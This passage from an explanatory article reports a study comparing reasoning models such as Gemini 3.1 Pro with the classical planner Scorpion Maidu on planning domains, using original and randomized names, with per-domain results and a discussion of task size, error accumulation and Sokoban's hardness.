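Every reasoning model solved fewer tasks when the names were random. The drop was 6 percent for Gemini 3.1 Pro, the strongest of them, compared with 26 percent for GPT-5 and 41 percent for DeepSeek-R1. In its written reasoning, Gemini often identified four of the domains, including the blocks world and Sokoban, from the structure of their rules. But it solved only seven fewer tasks in total across the four domains it never identified, so familiarity with the domain cannot fully explain its success.

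The totals hide large differences between domains:

| Domain (45 tasks each) | Largest tasks | Gemini 3.1 Pro, original names | Gemini 3.1 Pro, random names | Scorpion Maidu |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blocks world | 477 blocks | 34 | 31 | 29 |
| Childsnack (serving sandwiches) | 284 children | 44 | 40 | 23 |
| Floortile (painting a pattern) | 899 tiles | 25 | 18 | 21 |
| Miconic (running a lift) | 470 passengers | 36 | 35 | 45 |
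| Rovers (exploring a planet) | 29 rovers | 16 | 15 | 31 |
| Sokoban | 78 boxes | 15 | 14 | 22 |
| Spanner (collecting tools) | 474 spanners | 45 | 44 | 30 |
| Transport (delivering packages) | 49 vehicles | 30 | 34 | 33 |

Gemini 3.1 Pro's overall lead over Scorpion Maidu comes mainly from Childsnack and Spanner, where the same action patterns repeat. Small differences mean little because each model had only one attempt. For example, Gemini 3.1 Pro solved four more Transport tasks with random names than with the original ones.

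A planning task can be large without being hard in the sense of complexity theory. A lift can carry passengers one at a time, and in the blocks world, Corrêa and colleagues found that Gemini 3.1 Pro often unstacked all the blocks and then built the required stacks. With hundreds of blocks, this means keeping careful track of many steps, but it requires no search through alternatives.

Models can also fail on large tasks because errors in individual steps accumulate. If a model has a 99.9 percent chance of writing each step correctly, independently of the others, a 1,000-step plan is correct only about 37 percent of the time. Corrêa and colleagues report totals by domain, not by task size, so their tables do not show how quickly success falls as tasks grow.

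Sokoban is the closest match to the theory, because finding any plan at all is PSPACE-hard in general. Gemini 3.1 Pro solved a third of the Sokoban tasks, and the planner Scorpion Maidu solved almost half. Scorpion Maidu had 30 minutes and 8 gigabytes of memory per task, and Gemini had a limit on its reasoning tokens, so some of the unsolved tasks may only have needed more computation.
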